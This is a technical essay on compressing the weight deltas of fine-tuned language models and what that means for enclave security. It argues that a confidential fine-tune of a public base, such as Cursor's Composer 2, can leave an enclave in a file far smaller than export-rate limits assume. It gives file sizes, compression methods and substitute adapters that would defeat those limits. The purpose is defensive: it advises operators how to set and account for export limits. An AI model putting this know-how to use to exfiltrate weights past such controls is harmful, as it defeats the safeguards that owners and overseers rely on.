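Absolute error could do harm because the network adds it to the output of the base weights, but it probably doesn't explain the loss of nearly all the gain on AIME. If the entries follow a bell curve and average 0.0024 in absolute value, storing only signs leaves a typical error of about 0.0018 per weight. That is 9% of a typical base weight of 0.02, compared with 2% in a light fine-tune whose entries average 0.0005. By the same estimate, dropping 90% of that light fine-tune's entries at random and scaling up the rest also adds noise of about 9%, and this usually does little damage.

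The damage from an error is proportional to its square only while the weights stay close to where they started. Shiromani tested DARE's random dropping on the R1 distillation into a 1.5B Qwen model. The distilled model's delta is 12% of the size of the weights, compared with 1% for Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct and less than 0.1% for typical RL and DPO stages. Dropping only half the delta's entries did 2.1 times the damage that the squared-error formula predicted. The large delta may take the model outside the range where the formula holds, or training may have made the model more sensitive to errors. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

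With more training, the delta may change in shape as well as size. If only its size changed, the ratio of its mean singular value to its mean entry would stay constant, but the ratio rose from 37 to 65 as the training set grew to 5 million examples, then fell to 59. A higher ratio can mean that the delta is spread more evenly over its directions, which makes low-rank approximation less accurate, or that some entries have become much larger than the rest, which makes sign-based approximation less accurate. The ratio could also change because training shifted from some types of layer to others, so this is only weak evidence of a change in shape.

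**Less consistent changes.** Longer training may also make the entries of a delta act together less effectively. Shiromani compared a delta's effect on a model's predictions with that of random weight changes of the same size. In supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 0.5B, the delta's effect was 59 times as large early in training, 8 times after 600 steps and 3.5 times after 10,000. As this ratio falls, random compression errors do more damage relative to what training achieved.

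Across these runs and similar ones on a 7B model, the compression ratio scaled roughly as the delta's size raised to a power between −0.7 and −1.7. If the four Llama fine-tunes followed the same pattern, the 4.4-fold increase in delta size would have reduced the ratio by a factor of 3 to 12. Nobody has measured this relationship on those models, but it would explain why compression got worse even if the relative error in the weights stayed the same.

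**Longer answers.** Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they give a result, so compression has more chances to cause a mistake that ruins the answer. If it causes one such mistake per 10,000 tokens on average, 98% of 200-token answers will avoid one, but only 37% of 10,000-token answers will. This could contribute to the poor AIME scores, but it probably explains little of the trend across the four Llama fine-tunes, which all learned the same kind of worked answer.

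#### Different methods fail on different deltas

Tests on small, older models complicate the explanation further. In *Dynamic Base Model Shift for Delta Compression*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) compressed GPT-2 models fine-tuned for seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The tasks' training sets differ greatly in size.

| Task | Training examples (approximate) | Fine-tune | 98% dropped at random | Signs only, untuned |
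|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 393,000 | 82.00 | 32.93 | 79.52 |
| QQP (are two questions the same?) | 364,000 | 89.64 | 63.18 | 88.42 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 105,000 | 88.27 | 58.46 | 85.81 |
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 67,000 | 91.17 | 71.44 | 89.45 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,600 | 76.80 | 76.03 | 69.22 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 3,700 | 80.39 | 81.37 | 79.66 |
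| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 2,500 | 65.34 | 63.90 | 55.60 |

Random dropping badly damaged the four fine-tunes with the most training data and left the other three almost intact. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, accuracy fell to chance. Storing only the signs, by contrast, did the most damage on CoLA and RTE and lowered the scores of the four heavily trained models by at most 2.5 points. The pattern was much the same for RoBERTa.

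More training therefore doesn't make a delta harder to compress with every method. How well a method suits the delta's structure may matter more, which would also fit the success of combining signs with a low-rank correction.

Huang and colleagues recovered much of the performance lost to random dropping by moving the base towards the average of all the fine-tunes and adjusting the strength of each compressed delta. With 98% of entries dropped, this raised the average GPT-2 score from 63.90 to 79.65, close to the uncompressed models' 81.94. But the shifted base needs an extra file that stores the average delta at one bit per parameter. MNLI and QQP probably dominate the average delta, so much of the recovery on those two tasks may come from the extra file.

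Errors are also uneven within a model. Xiong and colleagues measured how much each method changed the layer outputs of Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct. In the middle layers, BitDelta's average error was slightly smaller than Delta-CoMe's. In the last ten layers, BitDelta's error on the largest 1% of values was almost seven times Delta-CoMe's. An average over all the weights would not show this kind of damage.

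In the experiment with four training sets, the amount of data, the number of training steps and the size of the delta all grew together. A cleaner test of the size explanation would vary the amount of data while keeping the delta the same size, for example by adjusting the learning rate.

### What benchmark scores miss

Compression can preserve one ability while damaging another. On Qwen3-30B Instruct, BitDelta retained 74% of the gain in following instructions but left the model worse at programming than its base. A good score on a few tests is therefore weak evidence about behaviour those tests do not cover.

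**Refusals.** *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images* (2025) introduces Delta-DCT, which compresses deltas with the mathematical transform used in JPEG images. The compressed models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, on SafetyBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about safety, and BBQ, which uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias. Their TruthfulQA scores were also close to those of the originals. These results are encouraging, but a compressed model could choose the safe answer from a list and still comply with a harmful request in an open conversation.

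MMLU-Pro and GPQA mostly test knowledge that a base model could have acquired in pretraining, so they provide little evidence about facts learned only in fine-tuning. A two-bit delta has ample room for such facts, but D-QRELO approximates the weights without data, and BitDelta and Delta-CoMe use ordinary web text, so none of these methods gives priority to a fact that appeared once in a firm's records. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on invented facts, repeating some more often than others, and check how many it can still recall after compression.

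Li and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 20,000 tokens, so their AIME results partly test whether a compressed model can sustain a long argument. But AIME questions are short, so the results don't show whether the model can find and combine details from a long document. Small errors in the layers that link distant tokens could affect that task more.

Shi and colleagues tested compressed deltas on five kinds of AgentBench task in which a model acts through tools: querying databases, running operating-system commands, searching a knowledge graph, shopping online and browsing the web. One shared 7B model with five small compressed deltas scored within 3% of five separate full-sized models. This figure compares total scores, not the gains retained from fine-tuning, so the base model accounts for some of the result. Each kind of task also had its own delta, and Shi and colleagues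 acknowledge that workflows mixing several kinds need further study. A long project that combines them would give errors more time to build up.

### Two bits is still an eighth of the model

Even heavily trained models arguably still compress well by ordinary standards. D-QRELO reduces a 16 GB fine-tune to 2 GB and usually keeps most of its gain. Heavy training would then roughly double the file size compared with a one-bit delta, which matters to an engineer but leaves the fine-tune far smaller than the full weights.

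One bit may be enough with a better method. Xiong and colleagues propose PrinMix, which, like Delta-CoMe, splits the delta into directions and stores them at different precisions. Delta-CoMe assigns the precisions the same way for every matrix. PrinMix instead estimates the error from storing each direction at each precision, then picks the combination with the smallest total error that fits the storage budget. It then adjusts the second half of each direction to compensate for the error from rounding the first half. Compressing a 7B model takes about 1.1 hours on one GPU.

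The table gives scores for the R1 distillation into Qwen2.5-Math 7B, with every compressed version at one bit per parameter.

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 70.6 | 16.7 |
| Fine-tune | 86.0 | 40.0 |
| BitDelta | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Low-rank | 72.2 | 13.3 |
| Delta-CoMe | 82.4 | 30.0 |
| PrinMix | 82.7 | 36.7 |

PrinMix retained 79% of the gain on MATH-500 and 86% on AIME 2024, although the AIME score varied by about one problem between runs. On the 14B distillation, it retained 76% on AIME but only 35% on MATH-500. Xiong and colleagues also tried a quarter of a bit per parameter on fine-tunes they had trained themselves from a DeepSeek 7B base. PrinMix retained about 82% of the average gain in mathematics and programming, but they don't say that these models were heavily trained. D-QRELO cannot go below one bit per parameter, because it stores every sign.

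Comparing a delta with the full 16-bit model also overstates the benefit of having the base, since whole weights can be compressed without one. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that rounding the R1 distillation into Llama 3.1 8B to four bits per weight lowered its average score on five reasoning tests by 3.4 points. The rounded model takes about 4 GB and doesn't need the base. The D-QRELO delta for the same fine-tune takes about 2 GB but does need the base, and it loses 10.5 points on MATH and 20 on AIME 2024. For this model, using the base at most halves the file size, and it considerably reduces accuracy.

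The results for the Qwen distillations support delta compression more strongly. At two bits per parameter, the 14B and 32B versions lost less than one point on MATH and four to five points on AIME 2024.

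## What a small export can carry when the base is public

Companies already sell confidential models built from public ones. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, released Composer 2, a model that writes and repairs software. Customers could use it inside Cursor, but its weights stayed private. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base as Kimi K2.5, a 1.04-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

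Cursor trained Composer 2 from that base in three stages:

1. Continued pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, to deepen the model's knowledge of programming.
2. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.
3. Large-scale RL on coding tasks, in a close copy of the environment that customers use. This stage updated every weight.

The practice is common enough that in November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees criticised American firms for building on Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen cited Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash as examples, and that firms choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. According to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen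 models, including a fine-tune that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

The chairmen are concerned about dependence on China. The firms have a different problem because most of what they guard is already on the internet.

### Limits that rely on large weights

A firm can let outsiders use or study a model without handing it over by keeping the weights in a secure enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes enclaves in which hardware prevents even the machine's operating system from accessing the memory. The paper notes that a firm that fine-tunes a base model on proprietary data may count as the model's owner, so companies like Anysphere can use this protection too.

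Answers, measurements and other results still have to leave the enclave. Each file or result the operator allows out is an export, and one safeguard is to cap how much data exports can contain. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The limits take advantage of the weights' size, since copying them out takes so much traffic that the company should notice and block it. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until stealing the weights before anyone notices becomes very difficult, even for an attacker who has broken into much of its network.

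*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB of data, whatever method they used. This limit applies to both full weights and compressed deltas. But 10 GB is only 7% of a 70-billion-parameter model in BF16, while it is more than enough for the same model's entire delta at one bit per parameter.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes protection meant to withstand the world's most capable state hackers. It calls for hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, and it explicitly assumes that the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where that does not hold, "alternative controls are required".

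They had in mind the leading AI companies, which mostly pretrain their own models and keep them secret. For a fine-tune of a public base, the compressed delta should be compared with the outputs.

### Full models and their deltas

The table gives sizes for three models. The third column gives the size of a copy of the whole model rounded to four bits per weight, which needs no base model.

| Parameters | Full model, BF16 | Full model, 4 bits | Delta, 2 bits | Delta, 1 bit | Delta, 0.2 bits |
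|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.2 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB | 8.75 GB | 1.75 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 250 GB | 125 GB | 25 GB |

The evidence is uneven across the last three columns. Two bits usually preserved most of the gain, even in heavily trained models. One bit was enough for many light fine-tunes and, with the best method, for some heavy ones. At 0.2 bits, the good results come from light fine-tunes of Llama 2, tested mainly on mathematics and programming. The bottom row is an extrapolation, because the largest fine-tunes in these compression tests had about 70 billion parameters.

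The four-bit column shows that a usable copy of a model can be a quarter of its BF16 size even when the base is secret, so BF16 size is the wrong measure of how much must be exported. A public base makes the export much smaller than that only when the delta compresses to one bit or less.

A rate limit delays the export of a smaller file less. Suppose an operator sets the limit so that the full BF16 model would take a year to export. At that rate, a four-bit copy takes 91 days, a two-bit delta 46 days, a one-bit delta 23 days and a 0.2-bit delta less than five days. These times don't depend on the model's size.

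#### A year of answers against one delta

A rough calculation shows how the SL5 assumption can fail. Yao and colleagues cite traffic of about 100 million tokens a day for a popular fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B. If these were all output tokens of four bytes each, they would total 146 GB a year, slightly more than the size of the model.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* compressed chat conversations to 9% of their original size by using Mistral 7B, with a LoRA adapter for each topic, to predict the text. That is about 1.35 bits per token, if each token starts at 15 bits. At that rate, a year of output would take 6.2 GB. The full 70B model is 23 times as large, so a limit on volume can let the answers through and still hold back the weights for many years. But the one-bit delta is only 1.4 times as large as the output, and the 0.2-bit delta is smaller than the output. For a busy service built on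 a public base, no limit on volume alone could let the output through and hold back the delta.

### Ordinary research exports

Outside researchers who work on a confidential model want to export other things. No single source lists the sizes of these exports, but they can be calculated from the model's dimensions. The LoRA figures below are for Qwen2.5 7B, which has a one-bit delta of about 0.95 GB. The rest are for the example model with 8 billion parameters, assuming 32 layers and 4,096 values per layer for each token. Each number takes two bytes unless the table gives another figure.

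| Export | What it contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training log | ten 4-byte numbers for each of 10,000 steps | 0.4 MB |
| Written answers | 1 million tokens at 4 bytes each | 4 MB |
| LoRA adapter, rank 1 | 2.5 million numbers | 5 MB |
| LoRA adapter, rank 16 | 40 million numbers | 81 MB |
| LoRA adapter, rank 32 | 81 million numbers | 162 MB |
| LoRA adapter, rank 128 | 323 million numbers | 646 MB |
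| Sparse autoencoder for one layer | 537 million numbers | 1.07 GB |
| Activations of one layer | 4,096 numbers for each of 1 million tokens | 8.2 GB |
| Gradient from one training step | one number for every weight | 16 GB |
| Activations of all layers | 131,072 numbers for each of 1 million tokens | 262 GB |

Activations are the values that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. Researchers who study how models work often save activations in bulk. They also train sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into features a person can recognise. The autoencoder in the table has 65,536 features.

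Everything from the sparse autoencoder down is larger than a one-bit delta of the model under study. The 8 GB of activations from one layer is eight times the size of that delta, though an operator focused on protecting the 16 GB model might consider it a modest request. Logs and written answers are so small that a research team could export them for years before the total approached 1 GB.

Adapters need separate treatment because an adapter is itself a model update. If a researcher trains one on the confidential fine-tune, it encodes a change to that fine-tune and may be of little use without it. An adapter trained on the public base to imitate the confidential model is a substitute for that model. The two files have the same format and can have the same size, so the operator has to know which model the researcher trained the adapter on, and how.

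### Four conditions

A small export can carry a confidential fine-tune only if all of the following hold:

- the receiver knows the exact base and can get it;
- the fine-tune has the same architecture as the base;
- the delta compresses without losing what makes the fine-tune valuable;
- that value lies in the weights, and not in the data, tools or prompts around them.

Composer 2 makes a good test, because Cursor has published enough about it to check each condition at least roughly.

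### Knowing and getting the base

Anysphere did not name the base of Composer 2 at launch. According to the House findings that Bot Mutiny summarises, the base became public only after an independent developer identified it. On 20 March, Willison (2026) posted a statement from Moonshot that congratulated Cursor on the launch and confirmed that the base was Kimi K2.5. Moonshot added that Cursor had access to the model through an authorised commercial partnership.

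Members of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), by contrast, say that copies of a model are hard to trace because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Tracing thousands of products from the outside is hard, but one determined person may need only a few clues to identify the base of a single well-known model. Identifying the base is even easier for anyone who can read the weights, because a fine-tune differs far less from its own base than from separately pretrained models. An operator should therefore assume that an attacker knows the base.

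The attacker also needs the right version of the base model. In tests on WizardCoder, Yu and colleagues found that subtracting an earlier ancestor's weights can make an easily compressed delta very hard to compress.

Withdrawing a base after publication would do little to protect the models built on it. According to the House committee's report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. That could prevent overseas users from getting future bases, but people who have already downloaded Kimi K2.5 would keep their copies.

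If nobody outside the company has the base, a delta is useless alone, and the smallest useful export is the smallest usable copy of the whole model. Companies such as Anthropic are usually in this position. But if the company later publishes the base, or someone steals it, any delta that left the company earlier becomes usable. Similarly, once an outsider has one version of a model, the next may be only a small delta away, so the operator has to measure the delta from the closest model that outsiders could have, whether or not it is the official base.

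### New layers and new vocabulary

Weights that the developer added have no counterpart in the base, so a file has to carry them in full.

Composer 2 has extra layers that Cursor trained from scratch to guess several tokens ahead, which lets the model write faster. The main model still chooses each token, so someone who wanted only its abilities could leave these layers out and accept slower answers. Even if the extra layers made up 1% of the model, or 10 billion weights, they would take about 5 GB at four bits per weight, compared with about 130 GB for a one-bit delta for the rest.

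New vocabulary takes even less space. Adding 1,000 tokens to the example model with 8 billion parameters would add 8.2 million numbers to the embedding and output tables combined, or 16 MB at full precision.

Larger changes can leave no weight-by-weight delta from the public model. For example, if a firm trains a network of a different shape to imitate the public model, the weights of the two networks don't match up one to one. But firms usually build on a public model to save the cost of pretraining, and they keep most of that saving only if they keep the architecture.

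### How far continued pretraining moves the weights

The third condition is the least certain for Composer 2. RL alone often leaves most stored weights unchanged, and its small updates compress well. But Cursor applied RL to a private checkpoint that had already been through continued pretraining, and outsiders can subtract only the public base, Kimi K2.5.

Cursor reports that the compressed difference between one RL update and the next was "a handful of gigabytes" for the whole model. This figure describes weight synchronisation during training and does not measure how far the model is from the public base.

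The limited evidence on continued pretraining suggests that it produces much larger deltas. WizardCoder's delta from Llama 2, which includes Meta's continued pretraining of Code Llama, often has entries above 0.01, and the model stopped working when even a small share of the delta's entries was randomly dropped. Random dropping works especially poorly when entries are large, so other methods might still compress this delta.

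Rate-distortion theory gives a rough idea of how much the base still helps. For bell-shaped numbers and the same mean squared error D, sending the delta in place of the whole weight saves

½ log₂(σ_W² ÷ D) − ½ log₂(σ_Δ² ÷ D) = log₂(σ_W ÷ σ_Δ) bits per weight

where σ_W and σ_Δ are the standard deviations of the weights and of the delta. Weights typically have a standard deviation of about 0.02.

| Standard deviation of the delta | Comparable case | Saving per weight |
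|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | heavily trained fine-tunes measured by Li and colleagues | 2.7 bits |
| 0.01 | long continued pretraining | 1 bit |
| 0.02 | delta as large as the weights | none |

If four bits per weight are enough for the whole model, the delta of a heavily trained fine-tune should need about 1.3 bits per weight, which fits the finding that two bits usually work and one bit sometimes does. After long continued pretraining, the delta might need three bits. The formula is only a guide because it treats all errors of the same size as equally harmful. It also doesn't suit light fine-tunes, where the delta is smaller than the rounding error that a four-bit model tolerates.

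For Composer 2, one bit per weight would be 130 GB, three bits 390 GB and a four-bit copy of the whole model 520 GB. Where the smallest useful file falls in that range depends on how far Cursor's continued pretraining moved the weights. Only Cursor can measure that, and it could do so in an afternoon by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Outsiders can still be fairly sure of the upper end, because Cursor trained the model with four-bit values in its expert layers so that it could run quickly at that precision, and those layers hold most of the weights of such a model. The model's 2,080 GB size in BF16 was therefore probably never the right figure to use for security.

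### Weights or tools

Composer 2 runs in what Cursor calls a harness, software that supplies the prompt and the tools for reading and editing files, running commands and searching a codebase. Cursor tested both the base model, Kimi K2.5, and the fine-tune in this harness, so the difference in their scores comes from the weights. Moonshot tested Kimi K2.5 in a different harness, and its scores show how much the tools matter.

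| Test | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's score | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Composer 2 in Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | none | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |

On CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers, new weights raised the score by 25 points with the tools held constant, so the weights are clearly worth protecting. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing reported bugs. The fine-tune scored 8.6 points higher than the base in Cursor's harness, but less than a point higher than the score Moonshot reports for the base. Someone who took the Composer 2 delta to solve tasks like these might have done almost as well with the free base and better-suited tools.

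Part of the CursorBench gain may also depend on the harness. Cursor trained the model with the same tools that the product uses, and Kimi K2.5 had not been trained with them. An outsider with the weights but not the harness would probably get a smaller gain. The product's later history also suggests that the tools are valuable on their own. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product took the name Grok Build but kept the harness that had made it popular.

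The weights of a support assistant like Airbnb's may be worth even less to a rival, which would not have the bookings, customer records and company policies that the assistant presumably consults. But if a firm trains a model on its customers' records, the delta may contain some of those records, and losing it could breach their privacy even if the model were useless to a competitor.

Whether the base is public also matters for misuse, because a thief who takes a fine-tune of a public base gains only what the fine-tuning added. If that includes little dangerous ability, the loss is mainly commercial. If anyone could also reproduce the fine-tune cheaply from public data, there may be little worth stealing.

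### What an enclave operator should do

#### Set the limit by the delta

Thiergart and colleagues recommend setting the limit according to the model's size, so that exporting the weights would take unacceptably long. When the base is public, the limit should instead be based on the size of the smallest useful delta. The table shows the daily limits at which each file would take a year to export.

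| Parameters | Full model, BF16 | Delta, 1 bit | Delta, 0.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 44 MB | 2.7 MB | 0.5 MB |
| 70 billion | 384 MB | 24 MB | 4.8 MB |
| 1 trillion | 5.5 GB | 342 MB | 68 MB |

A year is only an example, and the period should be as long as the model stays valuable. If the weights contain private records, that could be much longer than the life of the product. Small models are the hardest to protect this way, because half a megabyte a day is less than the size of many ordinary reports with a few charts.

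#### Measure that size on the model concerned

Published ratios vary too much to borrow. Gain retained at one bit per parameter ranged from nothing to nearly everything, depending on the fine-tune and the method. The operator has the weights and can run the test inside the enclave:

1. Subtract the closest model that outsiders could have.
2. Compress the delta with several methods at several sizes, including the embedding tables.
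3. Measure the gain retained on tests where fine-tuning made a clear difference, and check separately for private facts.
4. Train small adapters on the base to imitate the fine-tune, because a substitute can be much smaller than any compressed delta.
5. Take the smallest file that keeps more than the owner can afford to lose, and set the limit well below it.

The operator should test several compression methods. Someone who had tried only BitDelta on the R1 distillation into Qwen2.5-Math 7B would have concluded that one bit per parameter was too few, but PrinMix kept most of the gain at that size. A better method may still appear, so the result is only an upper bound on the file size an attacker needs. The operator should therefore repeat the test periodically and after every new stage of training.

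The owner also has to decide how much loss is tolerable. If half of the gain would be enough for a competitor, the relevant file is the one that keeps half, which may be far smaller than the one that keeps 95%.

#### Count everything that leaves

A limit on each file does not limit the total. Ten 100 MB exports are enough to carry the example model's one-bit delta, and two are enough for its 0.2-bit delta. The running total should include exports by every person and project that works with a model, over the model's whole life. A limit that resets each day only slows the growth of the total. Thiergart and colleagues list this kind of accounting among the measures to use alongside the hardware cap.

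The count of exported data should not reset automatically when a new version of the model is released. If the new version differs only slightly from the previous one, the data exported earlier still describes most of it.

#### Where a few kilobytes may be enough

Some useful fine-tuning updates take up less than a kilobyte. An enclave that releases any results could not block a file that small by limiting how much data leaves.

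How serious this is depends on what the fine-tune added. The tiny updates improved mathematics and similar skills that the base probably already had, and anyone can attempt the same training on public problems. Composer 2 seems different. Cursor reports that RL raised both the model's average score and the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts. The second figure should have changed little if training had only made the model more reliable at giving the best answers it could already produce. This result and the continued pretraining make it less likely that a kilobyte-sized update could replace the full one, though nobody has tried to train one.

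Size limits protect facts better than skills. A 1 MB file can hold at most 160,000 unpredictable facts of 50 bits each, whatever the method. A strict limit on total export size can therefore protect a firm whose secret is a database of many millions of records, but not one whose secret is a way of getting good behaviour out of a public model.

For such cases the operator needs to control what leaves as well as how much. The SL5 draft suggests several controls that work regardless of the export's size. Only code that reviewers have tested and signed can run next to the weights, critical operations need approval from two people, and the enclave processes its outputs before release, for example by aggregating results or extracting only the necessary information. A dozen averages from an agreed experiment are easier to check than even a tiny file of raw numbers.

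The draft also treats a model's outputs as assets, because others can train on them to copy the model. A limit derived from the delta does not prevent this, and a commercial service sends out large amounts of output every day.

### The cost to legitimate research

Strict export limits affect some kinds of research much more than others. Suppose the owner of the example model allows a lifetime total of 100 MB, a tenth of the size of its one-bit delta. That is enough for 25 million tokens of written answers or 250 training logs of the size in the table, so researchers who test how a model behaves would hardly notice the limit. But it is only enough for one rank-16 adapter, or for the activations of one layer on about 12,000 tokens, perhaps thirty pages of text. Interpretability researchers who usually save activations and study them elsewhere could not work that way.

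Thiergart and colleagues propose doing all training, fine-tuning and interpretability research inside the enclave, where the data is, so that only conclusions need to leave. This keeps most of the science possible, but researchers must wait for approval of their code, do without many familiar tools and compete for the computers inside. Other scientists cannot check a result against the raw data unless they also gain access.

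The SL5 draft would disrupt training across several sites the most. Cursor trained Composer 2 on GPUs in three regions and sent weight updates through shared cloud storage to clusters in the United States and Europe. Under the draft, each enclave must be in one building, and any transfer above the limit must go on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that training across distant sites may become infeasible.

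Very low limits would also damage ordinary use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tests an extreme case, in which Haiku, a small Anthropic model, may ask the larger Opus only ten yes-or-no questions about a problem. On the GSM8K problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, Haiku recovered 23% this way, compared with 19% when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, the figures were 8% and 7%. A ten-bit limit would protect the weights almost perfectly, but it would give the user little of the larger model's help.

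A public base lets researchers develop and debug an experiment outside the enclave, where no limits apply and they can save any activations and gradients they like. Only the finished experiment has to run on the confidential fine-tune, and only a summary has to leave the enclave. For many studies, the interesting result is the comparison between the two models, which often fits in a few kilobytes that a reviewer can read line by line.
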